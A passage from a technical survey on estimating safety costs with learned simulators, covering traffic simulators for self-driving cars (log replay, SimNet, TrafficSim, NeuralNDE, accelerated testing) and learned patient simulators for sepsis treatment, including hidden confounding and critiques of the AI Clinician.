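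The repair helped somewhat on two other groups of LIBERO tasks, but on the group with the longest tasks the model still could not tell success from failure. It predicted failure for almost everything in that group, giving a value above 0.5 to only 2.5 percent of failing sequences and about 1 percent of successful ones. The low rate for failing sequences is therefore not evidence that the model could recognize failure. On the real arm, training on altered cup movements did not clearly improve predictions for picking up a cube.

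Another approach trains on altered actions without observing their real outcomes. Li and colleagues trained a second model on human labels of visible defects and used its scores as a reward, which produced the drop from 48.1 to 6.3 percent in the earlier table. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly rewards videos that follow the altered actions and look physically plausible.

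These rewards can remove visible errors, such as a cup that rises without contact. They are less suited to removing a grasp that succeeds in the video but would have missed the cup by a centimetre in reality, because the video looks plausible. An evaluator can only find that error by running the same actions on a robot or in a trusted simulator.

More failure data may not be enough if the network makes little use of the actions. *Scaling Real-World Robot Policy Evaluation via Discrete Diffusion World Model* reports that current designs struggle to learn how actions cause outcomes even with many failures in the data, and attributes this to networks that treat actions as background information. Its model instead processes actions, images and text together as one sequence.

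## Estimating collision risk in data-driven traffic simulators

When the candidate policy drives a car, the simulator mostly has to predict what other people will do. The tested car's motion follows from its steering and speed, but the drivers, cyclists and pedestrians around it make their own choices and respond to it. The simulators in this section use the positions, headings and sizes of road users reported by a car's perception system, instead of camera images. The safety cost is usually 1 for each collision, and evaluators report it per mile or per kilometre.

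### Log replay

The simplest simulator is log replay, which moves every other road user exactly as it moved in the recording. This works as long as the tested car drives as the recording car did. Once the two diverge, the other road users still respond to the recording car's movements instead of the tested car's.

Suppose the recording car drove at 10 metres per second with another car 12 metres behind it. If the tested car drives at 9 metres per second, it is 12 metres short of the recorded position after 12 seconds, and the replayed car, which doesn't slow down as a real driver would, drives into it.

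Replay can also miss collisions. Suppose the recording car signalled early before a merge, and a driver in the next lane braked to let it in. If the tested car merges at the same moment without signalling, the replayed driver still brakes, although a real driver might not have.

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, conclude that replayed road users seem far more aggressive than real ones because they never leave their recorded path. Hand-written driving rules such as the Intelligent Driver Model, a common formula for following the car ahead, produce drivers who are too accommodating. Simulators that learn from recorded driving are meant to produce behaviour between the two.

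### Training agents to react

Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *SimNet*, built an early simulator of this kind at the ride-hailing company Lyft, using more than 1,000 hours of recordings from 20 self-driving cars. Each training example is a bird's-eye picture centred on one road user, showing the lanes, traffic lights and nearby road users. A neural network learns to predict that road user's next steering angle and speed. To simulate an episode, the system follows these steps:

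1. Take a starting scene from the log, or generate a new one with a second network.
2. Predict the next movement of every road user separately from the current scene.
3. Let the planner under test move its own car.
4. Combine the new positions into the next scene, and repeat from step 2 until the episode ends or the tested car collides.

After five simulated seconds, road users were on average 2.99 metres from their recorded positions, compared with 4.28 metres for a version trained on only 10 hours of data. To test whether the agents reacted, Bergamini and colleagues put a stationary car in front of a moving one. The agent behind avoided a collision in 97 percent of scenes, while log replay collided in every scene. However, hitting a stopped car in 3 percent of scenes would still be very poor for a human driver.

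They then evaluated the same planner, which had learned to drive by imitating people, in both kinds of simulation.

| Error by the planner | Log replay | SimNet |
|---|---|---|
| Front collisions | 2 | 2 |
| Side collisions | 4 | 9 |
| Rear collisions | 60 | 2 |
| Passiveness (failing to move when it should) | 32 | 124 |

Some rear collisions in log replay were false, because the planner was only slightly slower than the recording car. Others happened because the planner did not start at a green light, which is a real fault. Both kinds disappeared in SimNet because the agents behind stopped in time.

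Passiveness errors rose by more than the drop in rear collisions could explain. The planner had learned to wait until the cars around it moved. This fault didn't show in log replay because those cars always moved. SimNet's agents, which also learned by imitation, had the same fault.

The planner had 66 collisions in log replay and 13 in SimNet, so the choice of simulator can change a collision count fivefold. Bergamini and colleagues did not compare either count with road tests, so their experiment does not show which is more accurate.

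### Training in closed loop

SimNet's network is trained only on recorded scenes, so it never learns to recover from its own mistakes, and its errors compound as they do in other rollouts. *TrafficSim* (Suo, Regalado and colleagues, 2021), from Uber's self-driving division, addressed this by running the simulator for 12 seconds at a time during training. Every simulation step is differentiable, so the network can be corrected for the effect of its early movements on later errors.

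The loss combines imitation with a penalty for collisions:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \lambda(t)\,\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{imitation}} + \big(1-\lambda(t)\big)\,\mathcal{L}^t_{\text{collision}}$$

The weight $\lambda(t)$ falls as the simulation runs because the recorded future becomes a poorer guide once the simulated traffic diverges from it. The model also draws one set of random numbers for the whole scene and plans all movements together, so when one driver goes first, the other tends to yield. The table shows the share of road users involved in a collision during 12 simulated seconds.

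| Simulator | Road users in a collision |
|---|---|
| Three motion-forecasting models | 2.90% to 11.00% |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 1.19% |
| One-step version of TrafficSim, trained on recorded scenes | 5.92% |
| One-step version, trained in closed loop | 1.28% |
| TrafficSim, planning ten steps ahead with the collision penalty | 0.50% |
| TrafficSim, with plans also adjusted during simulation to avoid collisions | 0.12% |

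Suo and colleagues also trained a planner on traffic generated by TrafficSim. That planner's collision rate was 10.73 percent, compared with 10.56 percent for a planner trained on real recordings, and they conclude that the gap between simulated and real behaviour is minimal. This result shows that the generated traffic is good training data, but not that the simulator's own collision rate is realistic.

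### Collisions per mile

To estimate the tested car's collision rate, an evaluator divides its total collisions by its total distance across all simulated episodes:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\sum_i K_i}{\sum_i D_i}$$

Here $K_i$ is the number of collisions in episode $i$ and $D_i$ is the distance driven. As with other rare failures, reaching a relative error of 10 percent requires about 100 collisions.

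Human drivers crash so rarely that they travel a very long way before having 100 collisions. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives an average of 1.9 crashes per million miles for US drivers. *Learning Naturalistic Driving Environment with Statistical Realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) gives about one per million miles, citing the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics. The table shows how far a car with the same crash rate would have to drive to have 100 collisions.

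| Goal | At 1 crash per million miles | At 1.9 crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, if no crash occurs | 3.0 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Estimate the rate with a standard error of 10% | 100 million miles | 53 million miles |

Feng and colleagues say that validation at the level of human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. One car averaging 30 miles per hour would take 200 years to drive 53 million miles. Deaths are much rarer than crashes, so testing the death rate takes far more driving than testing the crash rate.

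A collision rate also depends on whether it counts collisions or the cars involved in them. Yan and colleagues divide the number of collisions by the total distance that all vehicles travelled. If 1,000 cars drive 1,000 kilometres each and 100 pairs of them collide, this gives one collision per 10,000 kilometres. But 200 cars were in a collision, so the average car had one every 5,000 kilometres. Comparing the tested car's own collision rate with the rate for all traffic would therefore make an average driver look twice as dangerous as average.

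Crash rates depend even more on location. Yan and colleagues studied a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where the rate was 0.000121 crashes per kilometre, or one per 8,300 kilometres, about 100 times the US average. A simulated rate therefore means little unless the evaluator compares it with the human crash rate on the same kinds of road.

If TrafficSim's road users average 10 metres per second, they each cover 120 metres in 12 seconds. With 0.5 percent of them in a collision, and two in each collision, there is one collision for every 48 kilometres travelled, about 170 times the rate at the Ann Arbor roundabout. Even the version that adjusts plans to avoid collisions has about 40 times the roundabout's rate. The comparison is rough because it assumes an average speed and the roads differ, but neither could explain so large a gap. Yan and colleagues also report that imitation-based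 simulators, including SimNet, have much higher crash rates than real traffic.

### How background crashes distort the estimate

Suppose version A of a car's software causes 2 collisions per million kilometres and version B causes 6. Other drivers also hit the tested car 2 times per million kilometres. The table shows the measured rates with realistic and unrealistic simulated drivers.

| Simulated drivers | Version A | Version B |
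|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 4 | 8 |
| Cause 100 times too many collisions | 202 | 206 |
| Never cause a collision | 2 | 6 |
| Never cause one, and also avoid three quarters of those the tested car would cause | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Simulated drivers who crash too often make both versions look very unsafe and obscure the difference between them. To separate A from B by two standard errors, an evaluator would need about 102 million simulated kilometres, compared with 3 million in realistic traffic. With drivers who crash too rarely, the simulator still ranks the versions correctly here but underestimates both collision rates. Under a budget of 3 collisions per million kilometres, version A would pass with either kind of overcautious driver and version B with the most accommodating kind, although both versions exceed the budget in realistic traffic.

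An evaluator can look for this distortion by measuring how often the simulated road users collide with each other, excluding the tested car. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, calls this the scene collision rate. Comparing it with crash records for the same roads shows whether the background traffic crashes about as often as real traffic does.

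### What a realism score measures

Researchers mostly compare traffic simulators by a realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which the self-driving company Waymo started in 2023. Each entry receives one second of recorded traffic and generates 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. The score measures how probable the recorded future is, judging by those versions.

For each feature $j$, such as speed, distance to the nearest object or whether a collision occurs, the evaluation builds a histogram $\hat p_j$ from the 32 versions. It then computes

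$$m_j = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{t\in V}\log \hat p_j(x_{j,t})\Big), \qquad M = \sum_j w_j m_j$$

where $x_{j,t}$ is the recorded value at step $t$, $V$ is the set of steps with valid data and $w_j$ is the feature's weight. The final score averages $M$ over all scenes. Waymo's *Sim Agents*, the challenge page, explains that the 2025 version added a measure of red-light violations, so scores from different years are not directly comparable.

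In 2023, road users that kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287, the best learned model scored 0.645, and a copy of the recorded future scored 0.722. On the 2024 version, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) gives scores of 0.653 for SUMO, a widely used rule-based simulator, and 0.7511 for SMART, a learned model that predicts movements as a sequence of tokens.

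In the 2025 standings that *TrajTok* (2025) reports, SMART-R1 came first with 0.7855, just ahead of TrajTok with 0.7852. SMART-R1 adds reinforcement learning to SMART (*Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, 2025). According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, the company is not holding a formal contest in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open.

A simulator can score highly even if its crash rate is badly wrong. A road user moving at 10 metres per second covers 80 metres in eight seconds, and an average US driver has about a 1 in 10 million chance of crashing over that distance. If everyone in a simulator crashed 1,000 times as often, the chance would still be only 1 in 10,000. Because collisions make up a quarter of the 2025 score, the overall score would fall by about 0.00002, less than a tenth of the gap between the top two entries.

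Errors in the data can also inflate simulated collision rates. Cornelisse (2025), in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, sampled 5,000 scenes from Waymo's training data and found collisions in 4.2 percent of trajectories. These are almost certainly labelling errors, since the data show ordinary driving. In a simulator that matched these labels exactly, a road user moving at 10 metres per second would collide about every 2 kilometres.

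Cornelisse also scored an ideal driver that copied the recorded trajectories but never collided or left the road. It scored only 0.72, which would rank it 35th of 36 on the leaderboard. Adding one collision to each of the 32 versions cut the score from 0.82 to 0.57 in a cleaned dataset, but adding a collision at every step of a single version barely changed it. Cornelisse recommends separating safety from realism and treating collisions in ordinary driving as a hard constraint. That would suit a test of driving software, but a simulator for estimating risk also needs some drivers who make mistakes.

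The realism score can also be higher for a simulator whose agents collide more often. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a version of SMART trained on 52 days of human driving had the best realism score, 0.755. Agents that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves scored 0.725 but had a lower collision rate.

Montali and colleagues acknowledge several of the challenge's limits. Some entries searched for collision-free futures or discarded futures with collisions. This removes distracted drivers from the simulated traffic, and it may remove collisions that the tested car caused, which would make the car look safer than it is. The challenge also leaves out road users who appear after the simulation starts, so a simulator built to its rules would never show a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

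The challenge also scores only selected road users, so *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (2026) adds a second test that counts collisions, red-light violations and departures from the road among all moving road users in the scene.

### Calibrating the simulator to observed crashes

Yan and colleagues addressed the crash rate directly with NeuralNDE, a simulator of the Ann Arbor roundabout, where roadside sensors recorded every vehicle's path. A Transformer, the type of network used in language models, takes in the last two seconds of all vehicles' movements and predicts a probability distribution for their next positions. During training, a second network classifies trajectories as simulated or real, which pushes the simulator towards realistic ones.

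Trained only this way, the simulator can have an unrealistically high crash rate, because the log contains so few dangerous moments. Yan and colleagues therefore added a filter. When the sampled positions for the next step contain a crash, the filter keeps the crash with a certain probability. If it doesn't keep the crash, another network moves the vehicles apart.

They find this acceptance probability by repeated simulation. If $p_i$ is the current probability, $c_i$ is the resulting crash rate and $c$ is the real one, the next probability is

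$$p_{i+1} = p_i\,\frac{c}{c_i}$$

For example, if a probability of 0.5 produced 0.0025 crashes per kilometre, the next probability would be $0.5 \times 0.000121 / 0.0025$, or about 0.024. A second step adjusts the probability for each type of crash. If sideswipes made up 40 percent of simulated crashes but 20 percent of real ones, their acceptance probability would halve.

The calibrated simulator had 0.000125 crashes per kilometre over about 15,000 simulated hours, compared with 0.000121 in reality. The rates match largely because Yan and colleagues adjusted the simulator until they did. The same applies to the mix of crash types.

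Other results are better evidence because the simulator was not calibrated to match them. Simulated crash severity was close to that in police reports from 2016 to 2020. The distances between vehicles in near misses also matched the recordings, as did the post-encroachment time, the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another entering it. Yan and colleagues state that they knew of no other study that had checked simulated crash statistics against real ones.

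This evidence supports the simulator as a model of human drivers interacting with one another at one site. The filter causes a problem when the simulator is used to test a new car. Suppose the acceptance probability is 0.024 because most of the crashes the network predicts are its own errors. If the tested car pulls out dangerously and causes a genuine conflict, the filter would still prevent about 98 percent of the resulting collisions. An evaluator would need to exempt conflicts that the tested car causes, or calibrate the filter separately for them. Yan and colleagues also note that people may drive differently around a self-driving car, so the simulator may need further development to reflect this.

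### Accelerated testing

In a simulator with a realistic crash rate, the tested car seldom crashes, so the test must still cover a long distance. Feng and colleagues shorten the test by training the surrounding vehicles to challenge the tested car. Most of the time, these vehicles follow the model of ordinary traffic. At selected moments, one of them makes a dangerous move, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. Importance sampling then corrects the crash rate estimate for the added dangerous moves.

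Ordinary reinforcement learning failed to train these vehicles because crashes are so rare that very few of the training examples were useful. Feng and colleagues kept only the steps in which a crash was possible within about a second and joined them together. In one experiment, this discarded 99.3 percent of the steps. They rewarded the vehicles for reducing the variance of the crash estimate. The method underestimated the crash rate when the vehicles collected training data with their own changing policy, so Feng and colleagues used a fixed policy to collect it.

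In each test of the basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 0.32 percent of tests with the trained traffic and in 0.000016 percent with ordinary traffic, so each crash with the trained traffic is weighted as about one 20,000th of a crash on average. The weighted crash rate agreed with the rate in ordinary traffic. The table shows how many tests each approach needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 percent.

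| Setting | Ordinary simulated traffic | Trained traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m per test | 190 million | 91,000 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km per test | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 |

On the test tracks, a real Lincoln sedan running open-source driving software reacted to virtual traffic, so the car's physical behaviour was real but the other drivers were simulated. The counts in the table exclude the simulations used to train the traffic. The trained traffic can be reused, however, because the highway traffic also worked for a second driving system without further training, again with about a thousandfold reduction.

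Feng and colleagues call the results unbiased, meaning that the estimate has the same expected value as one from their model of ordinary traffic. They also state that tests in that model can represent a car's real-world safety, because the model comes entirely from recorded driving. Yan and colleagues later found that a model trained only on recordings can get the crash rate badly wrong, which gives reason to doubt this claim.

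Accelerated testing, like other rare-event methods, carries any error in the traffic model into its estimate. Yan and colleagues suggest using NeuralNDE as the traffic model in such tests, which would tie the background crash rate to real records, at least for roads that have them.

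## Judging treatment policies in learned patient simulators

A traffic log contains most of what drivers reacted to, namely the road and the vehicles around them, but a hospital record contains much less of what doctors reacted to. A doctor may notice that a patient looks grey and confused, choose a stronger treatment, and write down only the dose. A simulator fitted to such records can predict patients' outcomes accurately and still get the effect of the treatment wrong.

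Much of the research concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Too little treatment deprives the organs of blood, and too much fluid can build up in the lungs. Doctors do not agree on the best doses, so researchers hope to learn better ones from the records.

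### From hospital records to a simulator

The best-known sepsis simulator belongs to the AI Clinician, a system that recommends doses. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, built it from 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one hospital, in these steps:

1. Cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record, around the onset of sepsis, into four-hour steps.
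2. Describe the patient at each step with 48 variables, such as age, heart rate, blood pressure and laboratory values, and sort these descriptions into 750 clusters. Each cluster is a state.
3. Sort the fluid and vasopressor doses in each step into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions.
4. Count how often each state followed each combination of state and action.
5. End each episode in one of two final states, survival or death within 90 days.

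The resulting table of counts covers 18,750 state-action pairs. The 13,666 patients in the training data had about 14 steps each, which gives an average of roughly 10 records per pair. Common doses have many more records, and unusual doses have almost none.

If a death has a cost of 1 and nothing else has a cost, a policy's expected safety cost is its death rate. An evaluator can also assign costs to harm during the stay. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defines four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment to assess the AI Clinician, and a similar list could serve as a per-step cost. For example, a rule could assign a cost of 1 whenever a policy gives no vasopressor to a patient whose blood pressure has been dangerously low for hours.

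The length of the time steps affects what the model can learn. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, point out that vasopressors work almost immediately. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers on the drug within a single four-hour step, the record may show a normal pressure and a vasopressor dose. The model could then learn that patients with normal pressure benefit from the drug.

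### Hidden confounding

Suppose 1,000 patients have identical records at some step, but half are sicker in a way that doctors can see and the records omit. A drug helps both groups, and doctors give it mostly to the sicker half.

| | Mildly ill (500) | Severely ill (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate without the drug | 10% | 50% |
| Death rate with the drug | 5% | 40% |
| Share who receive the drug | 20% | 80% |

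Doctors give the drug to 100 mildly ill and 400 severely ill patients, and 165 of these 500 die, or 33 percent. Of the 500 who don't receive it, 90 die, or 18 percent. A model that doesn't distinguish mild from severe illness predicts that the drug nearly doubles the risk of death. The drug actually lowers the risk, from 30 percent if nobody received it to 22.5 percent if everyone did.

The missing severity is a hidden confounder because it influences both the treatment and the outcome. A policy that never gives the drug would have a simulated death rate of 18 percent, compared with 25.5 percent for the doctors. It would meet a budget of 25 percent, although in reality more patients would die under it than under the doctors' care.

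With more records of the same kind, even from a million patients, the model would still learn 33 and 18 percent, only with narrower confidence intervals. Testing on held-out patients does not reveal the error, because the same doctors treated them. Simulating the doctors' own policy does not reveal it either, because half of the patients receive the drug and the average of 33 and 18 is 25.5 percent, which is the correct overall rate.

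The size of the error depends on how strongly doctors' choices follow the hidden severity. The first row below has no confounding, so its simulated rates match the true rates.

| Mildly ill who receive the drug | Severely ill who receive it | Simulated death rate if nobody receives it | Simulated death rate if everyone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 26% | 26% |
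| 30% | 70% | 22% | 29.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 18% | 33% |

A modest preference for treating sicker patients can hide all of the drug's benefit. An evaluator can run this kind of calculation on a real estimate to see how strong a hidden factor would have to be to reverse the conclusion. When sicker patients get more treatment, the model underestimates the risk of policies that withhold treatment and overestimates the risk of policies that treat more.

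### G-computation and its assumptions

If the record included severity, the model would learn all four death rates in the first table. Averaging them over the whole population, with equal weight on the two groups, would give the correct 30 and 22.5 percent. This is the simplest case of g-computation, which the epidemiologist James Robins introduced in 1986 for treatments that change over time.

Sequences of treatment make the adjustment harder. A patient's blood pressure at hour 8 depends on the dose at hour 4 and influences the dose at hour 8. An analyst who ignores the pressure leaves the confounding in place, while one who compares only patients with the same pressure removes part of the first dose's effect. G-computation avoids both mistakes by predicting the measurements step by step under the new policy. Let $l_t$ be the measurements at step $t$ and $a_t$ the treatment that the policy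 $\pi$ gives after seeing them, and let a bar denote the history up to that step. Then

$$P(\text{death under } \pi) = \sum_{l_0,\ldots,l_K} P(\text{death} \mid \bar l_K, \bar a_K)\prod_{t=0}^{K} P(l_t \mid \bar l_{t-1}, \bar a_{t-1})$$

Analysts can't add up every possible history because there are too many, so they estimate the sum with rollouts. The method is the same as in the warehouse robot example, but here each prediction depends on the patient's whole history instead of only the latest state.

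*G-Net* (Li, Shahn and colleagues, 2020) lists three assumptions under which such simulations give the true effect of a policy. The first, consistency, is that patients whose recorded treatment matched the policy had the outcome they would have had under it. The second, no unmeasured confounding, is that at every step, among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice of treatment is unrelated to how the patients would fare under the policy. The third, positivity, is that whatever treatment the policy would give a patient, doctors sometimes gave it to patients with the same history.

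An evaluator can check positivity by counting records, and a model that extrapolates correctly does not need positivity. Counting cannot confirm the second assumption, that there is no unmeasured confounding, because the evidence against it would be in information the record omits. Evaluators therefore have to ask clinicians what they look at when they choose a dose, and check whether the record contains it. The record needs to contain only the factors that affect both the choice of dose and the outcome.

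G-Net replaces the simple regressions of earlier g-computation with a recurrent neural network that summarizes the patient's history. To simulate random variation, it adds to each prediction an error sampled from those it made on held-out patients. This assumes that the size of the errors does not depend on the patient's history, which is risky for a safety estimate because unstable patients are probably harder to predict than stable ones.

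Li, Shahn and colleagues tested the method on data from CVSim, a program that simulates the heart and blood vessels with physiological equations. Real records show only the outcome of the treatment the patient received. In CVSim, the researchers could run the same simulated patient under two treatment rules, train on data from one rule, and compare the predictions for the other rule with its simulated outcomes.

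### The AI Clinician and its critics

The AI Clinician learned its policy inside the table of counts, but Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling, not rollouts, for their main estimate of its value. They computed this estimate on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. On a scale where every death counts −100 and every survival 100, the doctors' policy had a median value of 56.9 and the AI policy 84.5. By Jeter and colleagues' simple conversion, these correspond to death rates of about 22 and 8 percent. A drop that large would be extraordinary. Komorowski and colleagues note that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments over the previous 10 to 15 years had all failed to reduce deaths.

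Jeter and colleagues noticed that a policy of never giving drugs also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models behind the AI Clinician. Hidden severity would produce this pattern, as in the example above. They also built their own version from 5,366 patients who all received both treatments. In one case, their version recommended no treatment for hours while the patient's blood pressure was below the recommended minimum.

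Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) reply in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that this was a different model with a different group of patients, and that a single patient proves little. They attribute the no-drug policy's high score to the reweighting, which keeps only patients who received no drugs, and these tend to be the healthiest. They add that their own policy gives more vasopressors than doctors do, whereas a bias towards untreated patients would make it give less.

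The explanation is plausible, but it does not show that the method is reliable. Reweighting is supposed to correct for differences in health, but it can fail if the 750 states don't fully capture how sick patients are or if the log contains too few untreated sick patients. Either failure could also affect the estimate for the AI policy.

The reply also describes a test of the simulator. Komorowski and colleagues simulated 2.5 million patients under the doctors' own policy and got a death rate of 22.47 percent and an average stay of 14.51 steps, compared with 22.5 percent and 14.42 steps in the records. They call these results very accurate. However, the model in the hidden-severity example reproduced the doctors' death rate exactly while getting the drug's effect backwards. The test shows that the simulator fits outcomes under the doctors' policy, but an evaluator needs to know how accurate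 it is under a different one.

Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Trajectory Inspection*, rebuilt the AI Clinician from its published code and compared simulated patients with real ones. They found that the simulator was wrong even under the doctors' policy. Real stays mostly clustered around a typical length, while simulated stays were most often short, and longer ones were steadily rarer. The average length, which the reply had checked, can hide this difference.

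They traced the error to the data preparation, which cut off each record after 20 steps and, for patients still in intensive care, added a final transition straight to their 90-day outcome, survival or death. The table of counts doesn't track time, so the model spread these artificial endings over all the earlier steps. As a result, a critically ill simulated patient could leave intensive care after four hours and survive. The same error would lower the estimate of any safety cost that builds up during the stay, as false endings did for the warehouse robot.

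Ji and colleagues also explain why the AI policy might favour high doses even though hidden severity makes treatment look harmful. In one state, 161 patients received almost no fluid and no vasopressor, and 13 of them died. Six others received a large dose of fluid and a vasopressor, and all six survived, so the model rated the aggressive treatment higher. This is an example of the optimizer's curse in small samples, because all six would survive 60 percent of the time even if both treatments had a death rate of 8 percent.

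Komorowski and colleagues argued that the AI policy does not recommend very rare treatments, because in 513 of the 750 states more than 5 percent of doctors had made the same choice. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where the recommended treatment was rarest. In those states, doctors had chosen it 1.5 percent of the time, or about six times per state. Those states made up 26 percent of all recorded transitions.

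Some of the simulated recoveries were medically implausible. Patients normally come off vasopressors before they leave intensive care, and only 4.9 percent of the recorded stays that ended in discharge and survival had a vasopressor dose in the last step, compared with 52.8 percent of the simulated ones. One real patient had died of respiratory failure related to lung cancer, pneumonia and chronic lung disease. The 750 states did not include the cancer, and neither fluids nor vasopressors could have treated it, yet all five rollouts from that patient's starting state ended in survival.

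Ji and colleagues chose these cases by looking for patients whose simulated outcome was much better than the real one, and for states where the policy's doses were unusually aggressive. A clinician then read the medical notes alongside the rollouts. An evaluator can apply the same method to any learned simulator. Simulating a policy of no treatment is also useful. If that policy has a lower simulated death rate than the doctors' policy, either the treatment does not work or the model has learned the wrong effect.

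### Better models under the same assumption

Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, replaced the table with a neural network that predicts how a patient's measurements change over the next four hours. Its input includes the three previous four-hour steps. They trained a policy on simulated rollouts of 10 steps, or 40 hours. The network sometimes followed the general trend of an organ-failure score, but its accuracy fell as the rollouts grew longer.

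They judged the finished policy with importance sampling and related methods rather than with this network, because a full model of the environment is difficult to learn in this field. They also acknowledge that factors missing from their data could be confounders. The model was weaker for the mildest and most severe cases, so they tested mixed policies that left those patients to the doctors. Two of the three estimators gave the highest value to the mixture that used the learned policy only for patients of medium severity, and the third gave all the policies almost the same value.

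Liu and colleagues' representation-balancing method, which prioritizes records that match the candidate policy's treatments when fitting the model, was slightly more accurate than a plain model in a simulator of HIV treatment. With 50 simulated patients in the log, its relative error was 0.062, compared with 0.067 for the plain model and 0.95 for importance sampling.

*Combining Parametric and Nonparametric Models for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Gottesman, Liu and colleagues, 2019) switches between two models during each rollout. The nonparametric model predicts what happened next to the most similar recorded patient who received the same treatment. It is accurate where there are many records but lacks a suitable match where there are few. The parametric model, such as a neural network, can predict anywhere but may be wrong even with unlimited data.

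At each step, the method estimates the error of both the copying model and the parametric model. For the copying model, the estimate is the distance to the most similar record multiplied by how fast nearby states move apart. For the parametric model, it is the largest error on similar records. A planning algorithm then chooses the sequence of models with the smallest total estimated error, which may mean accepting a worse prediction now to reach a region with better data later.

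In one test, an object moves toward a goal in a wind. Each step has a cost of 1, and the candidate policy needs 40 steps to reach the goal. The parametric model leaves out the wind and predicts 18. With the copying model, the simulated object never reaches the goal, because the records do not cover the part of the route where the candidate and logging policies diverge. Combining the two models gives a prediction of 31, which is much better but still 22 percent too low, because the combination has to use the optimistic parametric model where data are missing.

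The gains on medical simulators were smaller. For cancer treatment, the relative error fell from 0.021 with the parametric model to 0.019 with the combination, and for HIV it fell from 0.65 to 0.63. The HIV errors are about ten times those in Liu and colleagues' test on the same simulator, so such figures depend heavily on the policies and data in the test.

These HIV and cancer tests could not have revealed hidden confounding. In each test, the logging policy chose the treatment from the recorded state, with some random variation, so nothing outside the record influenced its choices. A method that does well in such a test can still fail on hospital data.

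### Patient world models in 2026

Newer simulators use larger networks and longer histories. The largest test among these studies is in *Learning a patient world model for health system simulation in intensive care* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They trained a Transformer on the records of a Boston hospital with 94,444 intensive-care stays. The model tracks 64 clinical variables and 25 types of event, and can predict a patient's condition after any interval instead of in fixed four-hour steps.

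The model predicted individual risk well. In pairs where one patient died in hospital and the other survived, it gave the higher risk to the one who died about 94 percent of the time. But when the researchers simulated 14 days of care 16 times for each of 670 new patients, the simulated death rate was too low.

| Within 14 days of admission | Simulated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Died in intensive care | 5.3% | 7.6% |
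| Left intensive care alive | 92.1% | 89.9% |
| Began breathing support | 44.2% | 29.7% |
| Time on two kinds of organ support at once | 0.63% | 1.16% |

The model underestimated deaths by almost a third, and simulated patients spent only about half as much time in the most serious condition as real patients. It overestimated how often patients began breathing support, so an evaluator who used that frequency as the safety cost would have overestimated the cost. These errors arose under the hospital's usual care, before any change in policy.

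Longer histories did help with one source of confounding. Some patients on one kind of organ support had just got worse, and others had just improved from needing two. The first group was 6.7 percentage points less likely to come off support within a day, and the model predicted a difference of 6.4 points. Two simpler models that used only the current level of support and elapsed times predicted no difference. Doctors know whether a patient is getting better or worse, so a simulator that leaves this out is more likely to confuse the effects of illness and treatment.

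Li, Wang and colleagues state that their model learns associations under past care, not causal effects. They use it to test the number of beds and the order in which staff handle tasks, but not treatment doses. In a test with 128 patients and few staff, putting urgent tasks first cut the total wait for those tasks by 15.8 hours per patient in the simulation and by 15.0 hours when they replayed the real patients' records. The simulation does not estimate how a delay affects survival, so a hospital could not use it to predict how many deaths short staffing would cause.

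*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) lets a language model compare doses of fluids and vasopressors in a learned simulator before prescribing. The paper argues that policies learned directly from records inherit the habits of past clinicians. But a simulator trained on the same records has a related problem, because those habits determined which patients received which dose.

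*EHRWorld* (2026) gives its simulator the patient's diagnoses from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of the stay. The diagnoses may supply some of the information about severity that other records omit, but they also give the model information from the future. If a patient's lungs filled with fluid because doctors gave too much, the summary might list that complication. The simulated patient could then develop it even under a policy that gave less fluid, and the simulator would understate the difference between that policy and the doctors' treatment.

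An experiment can test whether a dataset contains enough information about treatment effects. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) trains models to predict the future severity of sepsis with and without knowledge of the treatments that followed. If doctors' choices vary and affect the outcome, the treatment data should improve the prediction. If the choices don't vary or don't affect the outcome, a simulator trained on those records may give every policy about the same cost. Better predictions would not prove that the model had learned the right effect, because the dose also reflects what the doctor knew about the patient.

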